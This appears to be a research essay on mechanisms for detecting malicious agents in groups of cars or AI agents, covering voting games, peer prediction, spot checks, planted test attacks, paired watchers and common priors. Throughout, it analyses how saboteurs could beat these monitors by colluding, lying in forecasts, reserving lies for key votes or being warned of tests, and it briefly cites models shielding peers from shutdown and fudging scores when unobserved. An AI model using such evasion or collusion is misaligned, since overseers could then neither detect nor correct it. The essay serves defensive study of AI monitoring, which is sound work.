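Removal is a severe penalty in Pei and Strulovici's sense only if the target loses much more from it than it gains from an attack. With Behfarnia and Eslami's default values, a malicious node gains 3 from an unwatched attack and loses at most 4 by being identified, so the penalty is not severe. Nor is it severe if an expelled agent can return under a new identity. In either case, a group could act on a single accusation without deterring every attack, so the argument for negative correlation would not apply.

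Counter-accusation carries over more easily, because any agent can accuse any other. A target can accuse those who voted against it only if it survives the vote. Accusing therefore harms the accuser more when it fails, which is why Pei and Strulovici's witnesses want to accuse together.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument applies only if the target can retaliate after the principal intervenes. An expelled agent can retaliate only through allies that remain in the group, but an agent under investigation can still use its own vote. Their theory therefore fits the decision to investigate better than the final verdict. Investigating members at random is also far less harmful than expelling them at random.

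Blurring the response works only if the target can't see who reported it. In the local voting game, the neighbours vote publicly, so the target knows whom to punish whatever the group does next. A secret ballot would help unless conviction requires a unanimous vote, because a conviction would then reveal that everyone voted against the target. With nine voters and a threshold of six, up to three may have voted to acquit a convicted target, so each voter can claim to have done so.

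Whether AI agents fear retaliation is an empirical question. An agent that keeps no memory after a task may have little to lose from a later counter-accusation, but its training may still make it avoid accusing others. Researchers need to measure how often such agents report their peers, and a low rate would not by itself show that they fear retaliation.

The assumption about witnesses' private tastes also needs evidence. Pei and Strulovici assume that these tastes are independent across witnesses, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. The models that protected their peers from shutdown behaved like witnesses with a strong taste against conviction. If nine copies share such a taste, silence from all nine may provide little more evidence than silence from one.

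## Rewarding reports without knowing the truth

Voters in Behfarnia and Eslami's game earn rewards for correct verdicts, but nobody in the network can tell which verdicts are correct. Rewarding voters for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to hide unusual observations. Peer prediction addresses this by rewarding an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report.

### A report as a forecast

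Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for product reviews, where nobody can check what a buyer experienced. It works because two agents who watch the same target tend to see the same thing, so each agent's observation changes what it expects a peer to report.

In the running example, the prior is 0.2, the detection rate is 0.95 and the false alarm rate is 0.05. Suppose first that malicious targets always attack. Before looking, an agent expects a peer to get an alarm with probability 0.23. If the agent gets an alarm itself, that probability rises to 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.05, or about 0.79. If it gets no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.06.

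The agent reports only "alarm" or "no alarm". An organiser who knows the prior and the error rates turns the report into the matching forecast, 0.79 or 0.06, and compares it with what the peer reports. To pay for the forecast, the organiser uses a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating its true belief. (The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less.) One example is the quadratic rule:

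S = 1 − 2(x − f)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the peer reports an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The payments are:

| Agent's report | Forecast | Payment if the peer reports an alarm | Payment if the peer reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.79 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| No alarm | 0.06 | −0.76 | 0.99 |

If the peer is honest, an agent that has had an alarm expects 0.67 from reporting it and −0.40 from hiding it. An agent that has had no alarm expects 0.88 from saying so and −0.19 from making a false accusation. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as different observations lead to different forecasts.

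Rewarding simple agreement would also work in this example, because when one agent has an alarm, its peer usually has one too. It fails when malicious targets attack only 40% of the time and decide separately whether to attack each peer. An agent that has had an alarm then sees only a 0.29 probability that its peer has had one, so it would earn more by reporting "no alarm". Peer prediction still favours honesty here, but by a small margin. Under the quadratic rule, lying reduces an agent's expected reward by 2(f₁ − f₀)², where f₁ and f₀ are the two forecasts. This is 1.07 when malicious targets always attack and 0.07 when they attack 40% of the time.

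Watching also has a cost, and an agent that doesn't watch does best to report "no alarm" every time. The 2004 working paper of Miller and colleagues shows that the organiser can cover this cost by multiplying all the payments by a constant, which doesn't affect which report is best. Malicious agents can make honest reports much more expensive by attacking less often. If watching costs 1, the multiplier must exceed 4 when malicious targets always attack, but about 109 when they attack 40% of the time.

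The organiser also has to know the attack rate. If it assumes that malicious targets always attack, but the true rate is below about 57%, an agent that knows the true rate earns more by hiding an alarm, because its real belief is then closer to the forecast of 0.06 than to 0.79. Miller and colleagues suggest asking agents separately for their beliefs about such quantities, before they observe anything.

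They also propose larger payments to counter conflicts of interest. If shielding an ally is worth 4 to an agent, truthful reporting becomes more profitable with a payment multiplier above 3.7 when malicious targets always attack. When they attack 40% of the time, the multiplier must exceed 53. No multiplier works on a saboteur that doesn't value the payment.

Such saboteurs also weaken everyone else's incentives. Suppose a fifth of the agents accuse every benign target and shield every malicious one, and the organiser allows for this in its forecasts. An honest agent would then lose 0.36 by lying, down from 1.07, if malicious targets always attack, and less than 0.005, down from 0.07, if they attack 40% of the time. Honest agents still earn slightly more by telling the truth, but hardly enough to justify watching.

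### When everyone says "benign"

Peer prediction's central weakness appears even without saboteurs. In the running example with constant attacks, two honest agents agree 90.5% of the time, while two agents who always say "benign" agree every time. If the organiser pays for agreement, the agents earn more by ignoring their monitors and both always saying "benign".

The scoring rule doesn't remove this problem. Under the quadratic rule, an honest group earns an average of 0.84 per report, before subtracting the cost of watching. A group that always reports "no alarm" earns 0.99 and doesn't have to watch anyone. No agent in that group gains by switching alone, since an accusation would earn −0.26. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports don't depend on what the agents observed. Larger payments widen the gap between the two groups' earnings.

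Miller and colleagues suggested balancing the budget to counter collusion, so that each agent's payment comes out of another agent's account. The group as a whole then can't earn anything by colluding. But watching still takes effort that lazy agents avoid, so the lazy equilibrium remains more attractive.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that uninformative equilibria are unavoidable when rewards depend only on agents' reports. If the other agents' reports don't depend on what they saw, an agent gains nothing by looking. In several of the experiments with people that the paper reviews, participants reported truthfully, but in one they colluded on an uninformative equilibrium.

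### Answers that are more common than expected

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, changed what the organiser has to know. Each agent gives its own answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. In its usual form, this part of the score is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

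with a geometric average of the predictions. A second part pays for accurate predictions. The agents must share a prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it.

This helps most where majority voting failed, as with a malicious target that attacks 40% of the time and sets off only 41% of the monitors. Agents who had an alarm predict that 29% of the group had one, and the others predict 10%. The average prediction is about 15%, so accusations are almost three times as common as expected and earn 0.98 each. Acquittals are less common than expected and earn −0.33. An agent with an alarm therefore does best to report it, even when most agents had none. The group could also reach its verdict by comparing the actual share of accusations with the predicted share.

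Prelec's guarantee requires an infinitely large group, but later versions work with three agents. In one version, the organiser takes the second agent's forecast, raises it if the first agent reports an alarm and lowers it if not, then scores the adjusted forecast against the third agent's report. This method still relies on the second agent to give a sensible forecast.

Saboteurs can lie in their predictions as well as their votes. Suppose a fifth of a large group votes to acquit the malicious target. If these saboteurs make ordinary predictions, accusations remain more common than expected, and the verdict is right. But if they also predict that only one agent in a thousand will vote to acquit, the average prediction for acquittals falls to 21%. The actual share is 67%, so acquittals are now more surprisingly common than accusations, and the group clears the target. The saboteurs lose heavily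 on these predictions, but this deters them only if they want the payment. The organiser could limit the damage by using the median prediction, although this would change the incentives in Prelec's formula.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

Another repair looks at reports on several targets. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013 for reports with two possible answers. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, two agents receive 1 if they agree about a target they have both judged, minus the agreement to expect by chance:

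score = agreement − Σ Fᵢ(s)Fⱼ(s)

Fᵢ(s) and Fⱼ(s) are the shares of each agent's reports that give answer s, counting only targets that the other agent hasn't judged. Agents who always say "benign" agree every time, but they would be expected to agree that often by chance, so they earn nothing. Honest agents agree 90.5% of the time, against 64.6% by chance, and earn 0.26. At a 40% attack rate, their score falls to 0.04.

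A later extension, correlated agreement, allows more than two answers. It gives credit for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict. If one agent calls a target "suspicious" and another calls it "malicious", both can earn credit, provided the organiser knows that these answers tend to occur together.

Both versions need many comparable targets, and agents who use the same strategy for all of them. Gao and colleagues mainly object to another assumption, that each agent has only one piece of information about a target. In their example, students grade each other's essays and can see an essay's length without reading it. If everyone grades by length, the grades agree and vary from essay to essay, so the formula rewards the students.

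In a network, agents could accuse every peer whose identity number is odd. They would always agree, compared with 50% of the time by chance, so each would score 0.5 without watching anyone, almost twice the honest score. Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme that works without knowing the signals' distribution has this weakness. If the information the organiser wants takes effort to get and some other signal takes none, there are always settings in which every agent is better off reporting the effortless signal.

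AI agents might do this without intending to. If several models share a bias, such as the graders' sensitivity to a peer's identity in *Agents-as-Peers*, they will agree more often than they would by chance, and a multi-task score will reward the bias. Hiding names would remove one cue to identity, but graders may still recognize a peer by its writing style.

A saboteur ignores the payment here too, but the group could still use agents' average scores to discount votes. If a fifth of the agents always report the opposite of the truth and malicious targets always attack, honest agents average 0.15 over many targets and saboteurs average −0.17. The ranking reverses once saboteurs exceed about 47% of the group, because they always agree with each other, while honest agents sometimes disagree. This method also fails against a saboteur that reports honestly on most targets and lies only about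 the important ones.

Lehmann (2024), reviewing the many schemes of this kind, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Checking a few reports against the truth

If a group can sometimes find out the truth, a simpler option is to investigate a random share of targets thoroughly and pay the agents for correct reports about them. For the remaining reports, the organiser can either use peer prediction or pay everyone the same amount. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction works worse than equal pay here, even though it uses more information.

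Suppose an investigation always reveals the target's true type, malicious targets always attack, and watching costs 1. The organiser pays 10 times the amount by which reports match the truth more often than chance. An honest report earns 2.88 on average when the organiser checks it, and a report based on identity numbers earns nothing. With a flat payment for unchecked reports, watching and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy (best whatever the other agents do) if the organiser checks at least 35% of targets.

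Now suppose the organiser uses multi-task scoring for the unchecked reports, again multiplied by 10. Agents who use identity numbers earn 5 per report, while honest agents earn 2.59 and also pay for watching. The organiser has to check at least 64% of targets to make honesty more profitable. Larger payments widen the gap between multi-task scoring and flat pay. With a multiplier of 50, flat pay requires checks on 7% of targets and multi-task scoring requires 49%.

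An organiser who uses flat pay only has to persuade each agent separately that watching is worthwhile. With peer prediction, the organiser must also offer agents more than they can earn by coordinating. Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this result covers all the schemes they know of that don't require knowledge of the signals. They assume, however, that payments cost the organiser nothing, as with grades or points. An organiser who pays in money would also have to compare the total paid under each scheme.

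Trusted staff don't have to check every grader directly. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges graders in a tree. Staff check the top layer, and each lower layer earns rewards for agreeing with the one above. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, provided each grader knows its layer. A malicious agent near the top would undermine this scheme, because the honest agents below it would earn more by learning to repeat its lies.

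Spot checks at least reveal the truth about the targets they cover, whether or not a saboteur wants the payment. They also build a record of each agent's errors. But honest agents make mistakes too, 5% of the time in this example. A saboteur that already knows which agents are its allies doesn't make these mistakes, so it can lie in 5% of its reports and still match an honest agent's error rate. If the organiser investigates at random, the saboteur can save those lies for the votes it cares about most.

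### Planting attacks to test the monitor

An organiser that can't find out what happened can sometimes arrange events itself, so that it knows the truth. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) considers a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make. The opening example in Rahman's 2010 working paper is a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check the till each night. If she pays him for finding discrepancies, he can invent them, and if she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the check.

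To solve this, Ann takes money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a discrepancy, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he checks the till. Airports use a similar method when they add images of bombs to the X-rays they show inspectors.

Rahman works out suitable payments. Suppose the organiser plants an attack in 10% of rounds. It pays the monitor 1/0.1, or 10, for reporting a planted attack, and 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for reporting nothing in a round without one. A monitor that guesses earns an average of 1, whichever answer it gives. A monitor that watches perfectly earns an average of 2. The extra 1 exactly covers a watching cost of 1, so raising both payments by any amount makes watching worthwhile.

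In a group with malicious members, real attacks can also occur in rounds where the organiser plants no attack and the contract pays the monitor for silence. A monitor that sees an attack doesn't know whether the organiser planted it. If real attacks occur in 15% of the rounds without a planted attack, as in the watching game, a monitor with the usual error rates gets an alarm in 95% of the planted rounds and 18.5% of the others. Watching and reporting honestly then earns 1.77, compared with 1 from guessing. The organiser has to raise the payments by about a third to cover the cost of watching, but the monitor still does best to report every alarm.

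Rarer tests require larger payments. If only 1% of rounds contain a planted attack, the payment for reporting one rises to about 130. The organiser may not be able to pay that much, and Rahman shows that a limit on payments restricts the behaviour a contract can enforce. Within such limits, one contract can cover agents with many different motives. If the organiser knows the most any agent could gain by disobeying, it can set payments that outweigh this gain without knowing what the agent wants. This works only if the agent cares about the payments.

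The scheme's other weakness is that it depends on secrecy. Rahman acknowledges that it fails if the agent carrying out the planted attack tells the monitor. In a group that includes saboteurs, the organiser may choose a saboteur to stage the attack, and that saboteur will then warn its allies.

A malicious monitor can pass the tests even if it isn't warned about them. If it knows who its allies are, it can report every attack by anyone else and stay silent about theirs. Reporting a planted attack by a benign agent therefore shows that the monitor is paying attention, but not that it would report an ally. To test that, the organiser would have to stage an attack that seems to come from the ally, which is hard if the monitor and the ally can talk to each other.

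### Two watchers for each agent

All these schemes need an organiser to pay the agents. In a group that stays together, the members can instead reward and punish each other by how they behave later. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, showed that if at least two others observe each player, and everyone can make public announcements, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

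Two watchers are enough because the group can compare their announcements. If the two conflict, the group knows that one watcher has lied. It can punish both without working out which one lied, so a watcher that expects the other to be honest has no reason to lie. With only one watcher, the group would have to choose between the watcher's word and the target's.

*Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 2003) shows that costly monitoring doesn't prevent this if the players are patient enough. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) extends cross-checking of unverifiable messages to players who see only imperfect signals of each other's actions.

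When signals are imperfect, strict punishment also harms honest watchers. With the error rates in the running example, two honest watchers contradict each other 9.5% of the time. A malicious target can also cause contradictions by attacking one watcher and sparing the other. Both then report truthfully what happened to them, and the group punishes both.

Whether players can identify an attacker also depends on who interacts with whom. In *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Laclau (2012) studies players who see only their own payoffs, which depend on what their neighbours do. Cooperation is possible in general only if no two players have the same neighbours. Otherwise, the victims of an attack could not tell which of the two was responsible.

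The argument for two watchers fails if a watcher is a saboteur that doesn't mind being punished. Such a watcher can contradict an honest one to get both of them punished, which may be its goal. If each agent is malicious with probability 0.2, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two watchers is malicious and a 4% chance that both are, in which case they can frame the target without contradicting each other. Adding watchers would help because the group could then side with the majority, but it would require more watching. These methods also don't work for cars that never meet again.

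### Peer prediction on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models that answer questions. Several models answer the same question, and a separate and often much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is. It then reads a second model's answer and makes the estimate again. The second model's score is the improvement:

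score = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

The expert doesn't have to know the correct answer. An honest explanation earns a high score if it helps the expert predict other models' answers, including their mistakes.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

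In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of a model to deceive and tested whether the scores identified them. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, including at ratios above 100. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on what it reads, which increases the difference between a helpful and a misleading answer. They found the same trend with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

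The results were less consistent for individual pairs of models. Depending on the expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The correlation was 0.24 for a direct judge with 7 billion parameters. Users therefore have to choose the expert carefully, and Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.

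The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by field. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These experiments don't show whether judging a peer's conduct from its logs is more like biology or more like general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem states that if agents share a prior and each has one private answer, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. Agents who always say "benign" score zero because the expert already expects that answer. But the theorem doesn't cover shared cues of the kind Gao and colleagues describe. In the running example with constant attacks, honest agents score 0.24 on average, while agents who accuse every peer with an odd identity number score 0.69 if the expert knows they follow this rule.

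A second theorem does not assume a shared prior, but it requires large and diverse groups. For the running example, if agents' priors may differ by up to a factor of two, its formula requires more than 1,300 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

The experiments on collusion matter most for a vote about malicious agents. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models had been instructed to deceive and weren't trying to coordinate. Saboteurs that agree on a false story in advance would be easier to predict from one another's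 answers, and might score higher than the honest agents even as a minority.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none accused another model. The reward also affected the models only through training. An agent already working in a group has no incentive to score well unless it was trained to seek high scores, so peer prediction at that stage measures reports without giving the agent a reason to make them honest.

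## When agents do not share a prior

Most of the results so far require every agent to start from the same probabilities. The local voting game uses the same µ for all its voters, and Prelec's scoring method needs a shared prior. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee does not need one, but it requires more than a thousand participants. There is no obvious reason for cars from different manufacturers, or AI agents built on different models, to start from the same probabilities.

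### One lottery, known to everyone

A common prior is a single probability distribution p over everything the agents may be uncertain about. In a vote on a malicious agent, this includes every agent's type, every monitor's alarms and any connection between them. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, writes the assumption as p₁ = p₂ = … = pₙ = p. Each agent i then conditions p on its own type tᵢ and signal sᵢ:

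pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ | tᵢ, sᵢ) = p(t, s) / p(tᵢ, sᵢ)

Harsanyi's players also know p, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge, which is a stronger requirement than sharing a prior. For example, two cars could both start from µ = 0.2 while each suspects that the other starts from 0.3. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the standard formal model automatically makes the prior common knowledge, although the usual arguments support only the claim that rational agents share one.

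When the prior is common knowledge, each agent can calculate what the others believe, what they believe about its own beliefs, and so on without end. In the running example, the prior is 0.2 and malicious targets always attack. An agent that has had an alarm believes with probability 0.83 that the target is malicious. It also assigns probability 0.79 to a peer having had an alarm, and so also being at 0.83, and 0.21 to the peer having had none and being at 0.013. A peer that had an alarm would assign probability 0.79 to the first agent having had one, while a peer that had none would assign 0.06. These beliefs about beliefs form a belief hierarchy. Without a common prior, someone has to specify every level of the hierarchy separately.

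### Information or opinion

Harsanyi defends the common prior assumption by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann agrees that differences in belief should come from differences in information and experience. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg summarise the argument in *Common Priors* by saying that it would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on arbitrary features of an agent's starting point.

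Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each person.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, criticizes the idea of a prior stage. On one reading, the prior is only a device for describing agents' current beliefs. Nobody ever held it, so it is unclear what someone who assumes a common prior is accepting. On the other reading, agents held the prior before they learned anything. Gul considers this reading distinctly non-Bayesian and also objects that it has agents assign probabilities to their own actions.

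Gul's objection is weaker for machines, because they can have a real prior stage. A standards body could install the same µ in every car at the factory, and an operator could put it in every AI agent's instructions. The common prior would then be a design decision, and publishing µ would bring it close to common knowledge. The chosen µ might still be wrong for a particular road or team, and an AI agent might not use it.

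Harsanyi's defence is hard to apply to AI agents that receive no such number. Two models trained on different text may judge the same peer differently. If training counts as information, this is a difference in information, and the doctrine still holds. But then the common prior is whatever the models believed before training, which nobody can write down.

### Why agents with one prior cannot agree to disagree

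Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, showed that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence.

The proof starts with the set P of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open, which each person's information divides into cells. If the first person's probability for the event is q₁ in every cell inside P, then their probability given P is also q₁, because it is an average over those cells. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability given P is q₂. Since they share a prior, their probabilities given P are the same, so q₁ = q₂.

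In the running example, suppose one watcher has had an alarm and another hasn't, so their probabilities are 0.83 and 0.013. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. With error rates of 5% each way, an alarm and a silence cancel exactly, and both watchers return to their shared prior of 0.2. If they had started from priors of 0.1 and 0.3, and each knew the other's prior, they would return to those priors and still disagree despite having the same evidence.

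This suggests that we can test why two agents disagree by telling each the other's probability. Both should revise their own if they have seen different evidence, but neither has a reason to if they differ only in their priors.

Aumann's theorem requires more than people knowing each other's probabilities. In Aumann's example, four states are equally likely, and one person assigns an event a probability of 1/2 while the other assigns it 1/3. Each knows the other's probability, but the second person isn't sure that the first knows theirs, and the disagreement can last.

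People do disagree openly and at length, and Morris considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Aumann had already called the argument inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Lederman adds that the theorem requires common knowledge of, among other things, which prior people share and the fact that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Weakening any of these conditions allows people with a common prior to disagree openly.

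Aumann's theorem assumes that two people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other. In a group with saboteurs, it fails for the simpler reason that agents can't assume their peers are honest. An agent that hears a peer report 0.013 has to consider that the peer may be lying, so a lasting disagreement is weak evidence about anyone's prior.

### How deep the assumption goes

In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) asked what a common prior implies for an agent that follows the hierarchy of beliefs only up to some level. In Lipman's example, an asset is worth 1 or 2. The owner thinks the probability of the lower value is 2/3, and a buyer thinks it is 1/3. The owner therefore expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, so both expect to gain from trading at 3/2. If they shared a prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expect to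 gain.

Lipman then builds a model with a common prior that reproduces these beliefs, using many equally likely copies of each state. The owner's information groups two low-value copies with one high-value copy, so the owner still assigns the low value probability 2/3. The buyer's information groups one low-value copy with two high-value copies. The owner's groups use up the low-value copies first, and in the remaining states the owner is certain that the asset is worth 2. But with 2ᴺ copies of each state, an agent at the first copy has the same beliefs as in the original example up to level N.

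Lipman proves that in any model with finitely many states, a common prior restricts the agents' beliefs at any finite level only by requiring them to agree about what is possible. Asking agents about their beliefs, and about their beliefs about each other's beliefs, can therefore never show that they lack a common prior unless one of them rules out something that another considers possible.

This makes a common prior look like a mild assumption in general, but it doesn't justify the voting game's assumptions, which are far more restrictive. Lipman's construction replaces different priors with different private information, which requires more types than "malicious" and "benign". Behfarnia and Eslami use only those two types and one µ that everybody applies to everybody.

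### Three voters, one target

Suppose every benign agent watches, the reward b is 3, a vote costs 1 and the chance p_k of a correct verdict is 0.5. Malicious targets attack 30% of the time, and everybody knows this. Under the voting formula, the average advantage of voting over abstaining is then

1.5 × [1 − 2µ(1 − 0.3)] − 1 = 0.5 − 2.1µ

| Voter's prior µ | Advantage of voting | Choice | Attack rate that would leave it undecided |
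|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.29 | Votes | None: it always votes |
| 0.2 | +0.08 | Votes | 17% |
| 0.3 | −0.13 | Abstains | 44% |

The mixed equilibrium requires voters to be indifferent, but no attack rate makes agents with all three priors indifferent at once, so it no longer exists. This hurts the group when the target is innocent. Suppose nine benign agents have watched the target, three with each prior, and clearing it takes seven votes. Only six of them vote, so the target stays under suspicion. If all nine had the average prior of 0.2, they would all vote and clear it.

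Agents can easily end up with different priors. If malicious cars are more common in one area than in another, a car that drives between the two may arrive with the wrong prior.

Different priors also make votes harder to interpret. Suppose that voters convict only above 0.75, as in the earlier example, and that malicious targets always attack. After one alarm, an agent with a prior of 0.2 is at 0.83 and convicts, while an agent with a prior of 0.1 is at 0.68 and acquits. If a colleague who has also had an alarm assumes that everyone started from 0.2, it will take this acquittal to mean that the other agent's monitor raised no alarm. The colleague's belief then drops from 0.83 to 0.20, even though the two alarms together would justify 0.99.

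Shared evidence makes different priors matter less, but it does not remove the disagreement. A prior of 0.3 gives odds nearly four times as high as a prior of 0.1, and Bayes' rule preserves that ratio however much evidence the two agents share. After two alarms, however, their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, so the ratio hardly matters. This fits the argument of *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that dropping the common prior does not make every outcome possible. Different priors cause the most difficulty when evidence is scarce, as it is when malicious agents attack rarely.

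### Can experience supply the prior?

If agents could learn the true share of malicious peers, their priors would converge and the debate would matter much less. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) studies what players come to believe when they play the same game many times. It looks for self-confirming equilibria, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

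What players can learn depends on the feedback they get. If they see everyone's type after each round, their beliefs must match the true distribution, but if they see nothing, they can keep any belief forever. A vote on an unverifiable matter gives partial feedback, because the agents see each other's votes and their own alarms but never learn the target's type.

In an example by Dekel and colleagues, players who know the true share of each type can still misjudge how another player's moves depend on its type. Player R has type +1 two thirds of the time and type −1 otherwise, and always plays the number that matches its type. Player C sees R's moves but not its types. C may believe that R plays +1 whenever its type is −1, and picks +1 or −1 with equal probability when its type is +1. R would then also play +1 two thirds of the time, so C's observations never contradict this belief. C therefore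 keeps choosing the wrong response.

The voting game has the same problem in reverse. A watcher that meets each peer only once can learn how often its monitor raises an alarm, which is

β + µq(α − β)

With the usual error rates, this is 0.05 + 0.9µq. The monitor raises an alarm in 10.4% of encounters if 20% of peers are malicious and attack 30% of the time, but also if 10% are malicious and attack 60% of the time, or if 30% are malicious and attack 20% of the time. Agents can therefore learn the product µq from experience, but not µ or q separately.

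If the three voters above each adopt the attack rate that fits their own prior, their advantages from voting become 0.38, 0.08 and −0.22. After any amount of experience they are further apart than before, even though each has updated correctly.

Observing each peer twice would help, because repeated alarms are more common when a few peers attack often. Both observations would raise an alarm for 3.7% of peers if the true share of malicious peers is 10%, 2.2% if it is 20%, and 1.8% if it is 30%. Distinguishing 20% from 30% would still require observing a few thousand peers, and a malicious agent that varies its attack rate would make the calculation unreliable. A team that stays together for months might be able to use this method, but cars that pass each other once cannot observe the same peer twice.

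Agents that don't take part learn even less. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, a player can stay out for a payoff of 0 or go in and get either 2 or −1. A player who thinks the probability of getting −1 is above 2/3 stays out, and so never learns whether that belief is correct. Similarly, a defender whose prior is below the threshold in the watching game doesn't watch, and so never learns whether its prior is correct.

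Dekel and colleagues draw a conclusion that cuts both ways. Feedback good enough to teach players how the others behave will usually also teach them the true distribution of types, and their priors will then agree. An equilibrium in which players know each other's strategies but permanently disagree about types is therefore hard to explain as a result of learning. Analysts can't repair the voting game just by giving each agent its own µ and solving for an equilibrium as before. (Dekel and colleagues don't defend the common prior either, and accept that some situations are better modelled without it.)

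The agents might need a lot of feedback, even if it is perfect. The economist Liang finds that the robustness of a predicted outcome depends on how strictly players prefer it and how hard it is to draw inferences from the data. A voter with a prior of 0.2 only slightly prefers voting, and would abstain if its prior were above 0.238. To estimate µ within that margin of 0.038 95% of the time, it would have to learn the true types of more than 400 peers.

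### What a language model's prior would be

These calculations assume that each agent has a prior, whether or not the others share it. For an agent built on a language model, that is an empirical claim. The model produces a probability when its instructions or task require one, rather than storing a value of µ. That probability may depend on how the question is worded.

In experiments from 2026, Claude almost always repeated its votes in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, but the order of presentation swayed the graders in *Agents-as-Peers*. Agents of this kind may vote consistently on identical input but still disagree when they read the same log in different orders. Such a disagreement comes from the reading order, not from information in Harsanyi's sense or a settled difference of opinion.

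Votes and grades are only indirect evidence about priors. A direct test would ask an agent for four probabilities: that a peer is malicious, that an alarm occurs if the peer is malicious, that an alarm occurs if it isn't, and that the peer is malicious given an alarm. The first three determine the fourth by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent states a prior of 0.2 and the usual error rates, then answers 0.95 for the fourth. The coherent answer is 0.83, and 0.95 would be right only if the prior were 0.5. The agent's answers therefore imply two different priors, and an operator who supplies µ in its instructions can't be sure which one it will act on.

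The test would have to be repeated with irrelevant changes of wording, and it would also have to cover what the agent thinks its peers believe. Models do respond to observers to some extent. For example, some models grading a peer fudged its scores only when they thought humans weren't watching. But adjusting to an audience requires much less than the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs that an equilibrium needs.

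### Copies of one model, and agents that change sides

Copies of one model seem the best candidates for a common prior. The philosopher and economist Hedoin proposes basing the common prior assumption on symmetric reasoning, which roughly means that players expect each other to draw the same conclusions from the same situation. Copies with the same instructions have better grounds for that expectation than most people do.

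However, the shared training that makes copies likely to share a prior also makes their types dependent. If somebody tampered with the model during training, every copy may be malicious. With nine agents that are each malicious with probability 0.2, independent draws produce a malicious majority 2% of the time. If all nine always have the same type, this happens 20% of the time, and no rule for counting votes helps in those cases because every voter is malicious.

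In intermediate cases, an agent's own type is partial evidence about the other copies' types. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all copies take their type from one draw, and otherwise nature draws each type separately. A benign copy then assigns another copy a 0.1 probability of being malicious, a malicious copy assigns it 0.6, and an outsider assigns it 0.2. All three start from the same prior. If the group then proves that one copy is malicious, an outsider should raise its belief about each of the others from 0.2 to 0.6. A benign copy should raise its belief only from 0.1 to 0.2, because its own type shows that the copies didn't all share one draw. An outside operator therefore has good reason to investigate the rest after a single conviction.

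A common prior can describe this dependence because it is a joint distribution over all the agents' types, but Behfarnia and Eslami's formula for p_k treats each remaining voter as an independent draw. The formula therefore gives the wrong probability of a correct verdict for a team of copies, even if every copy knows the right µ.

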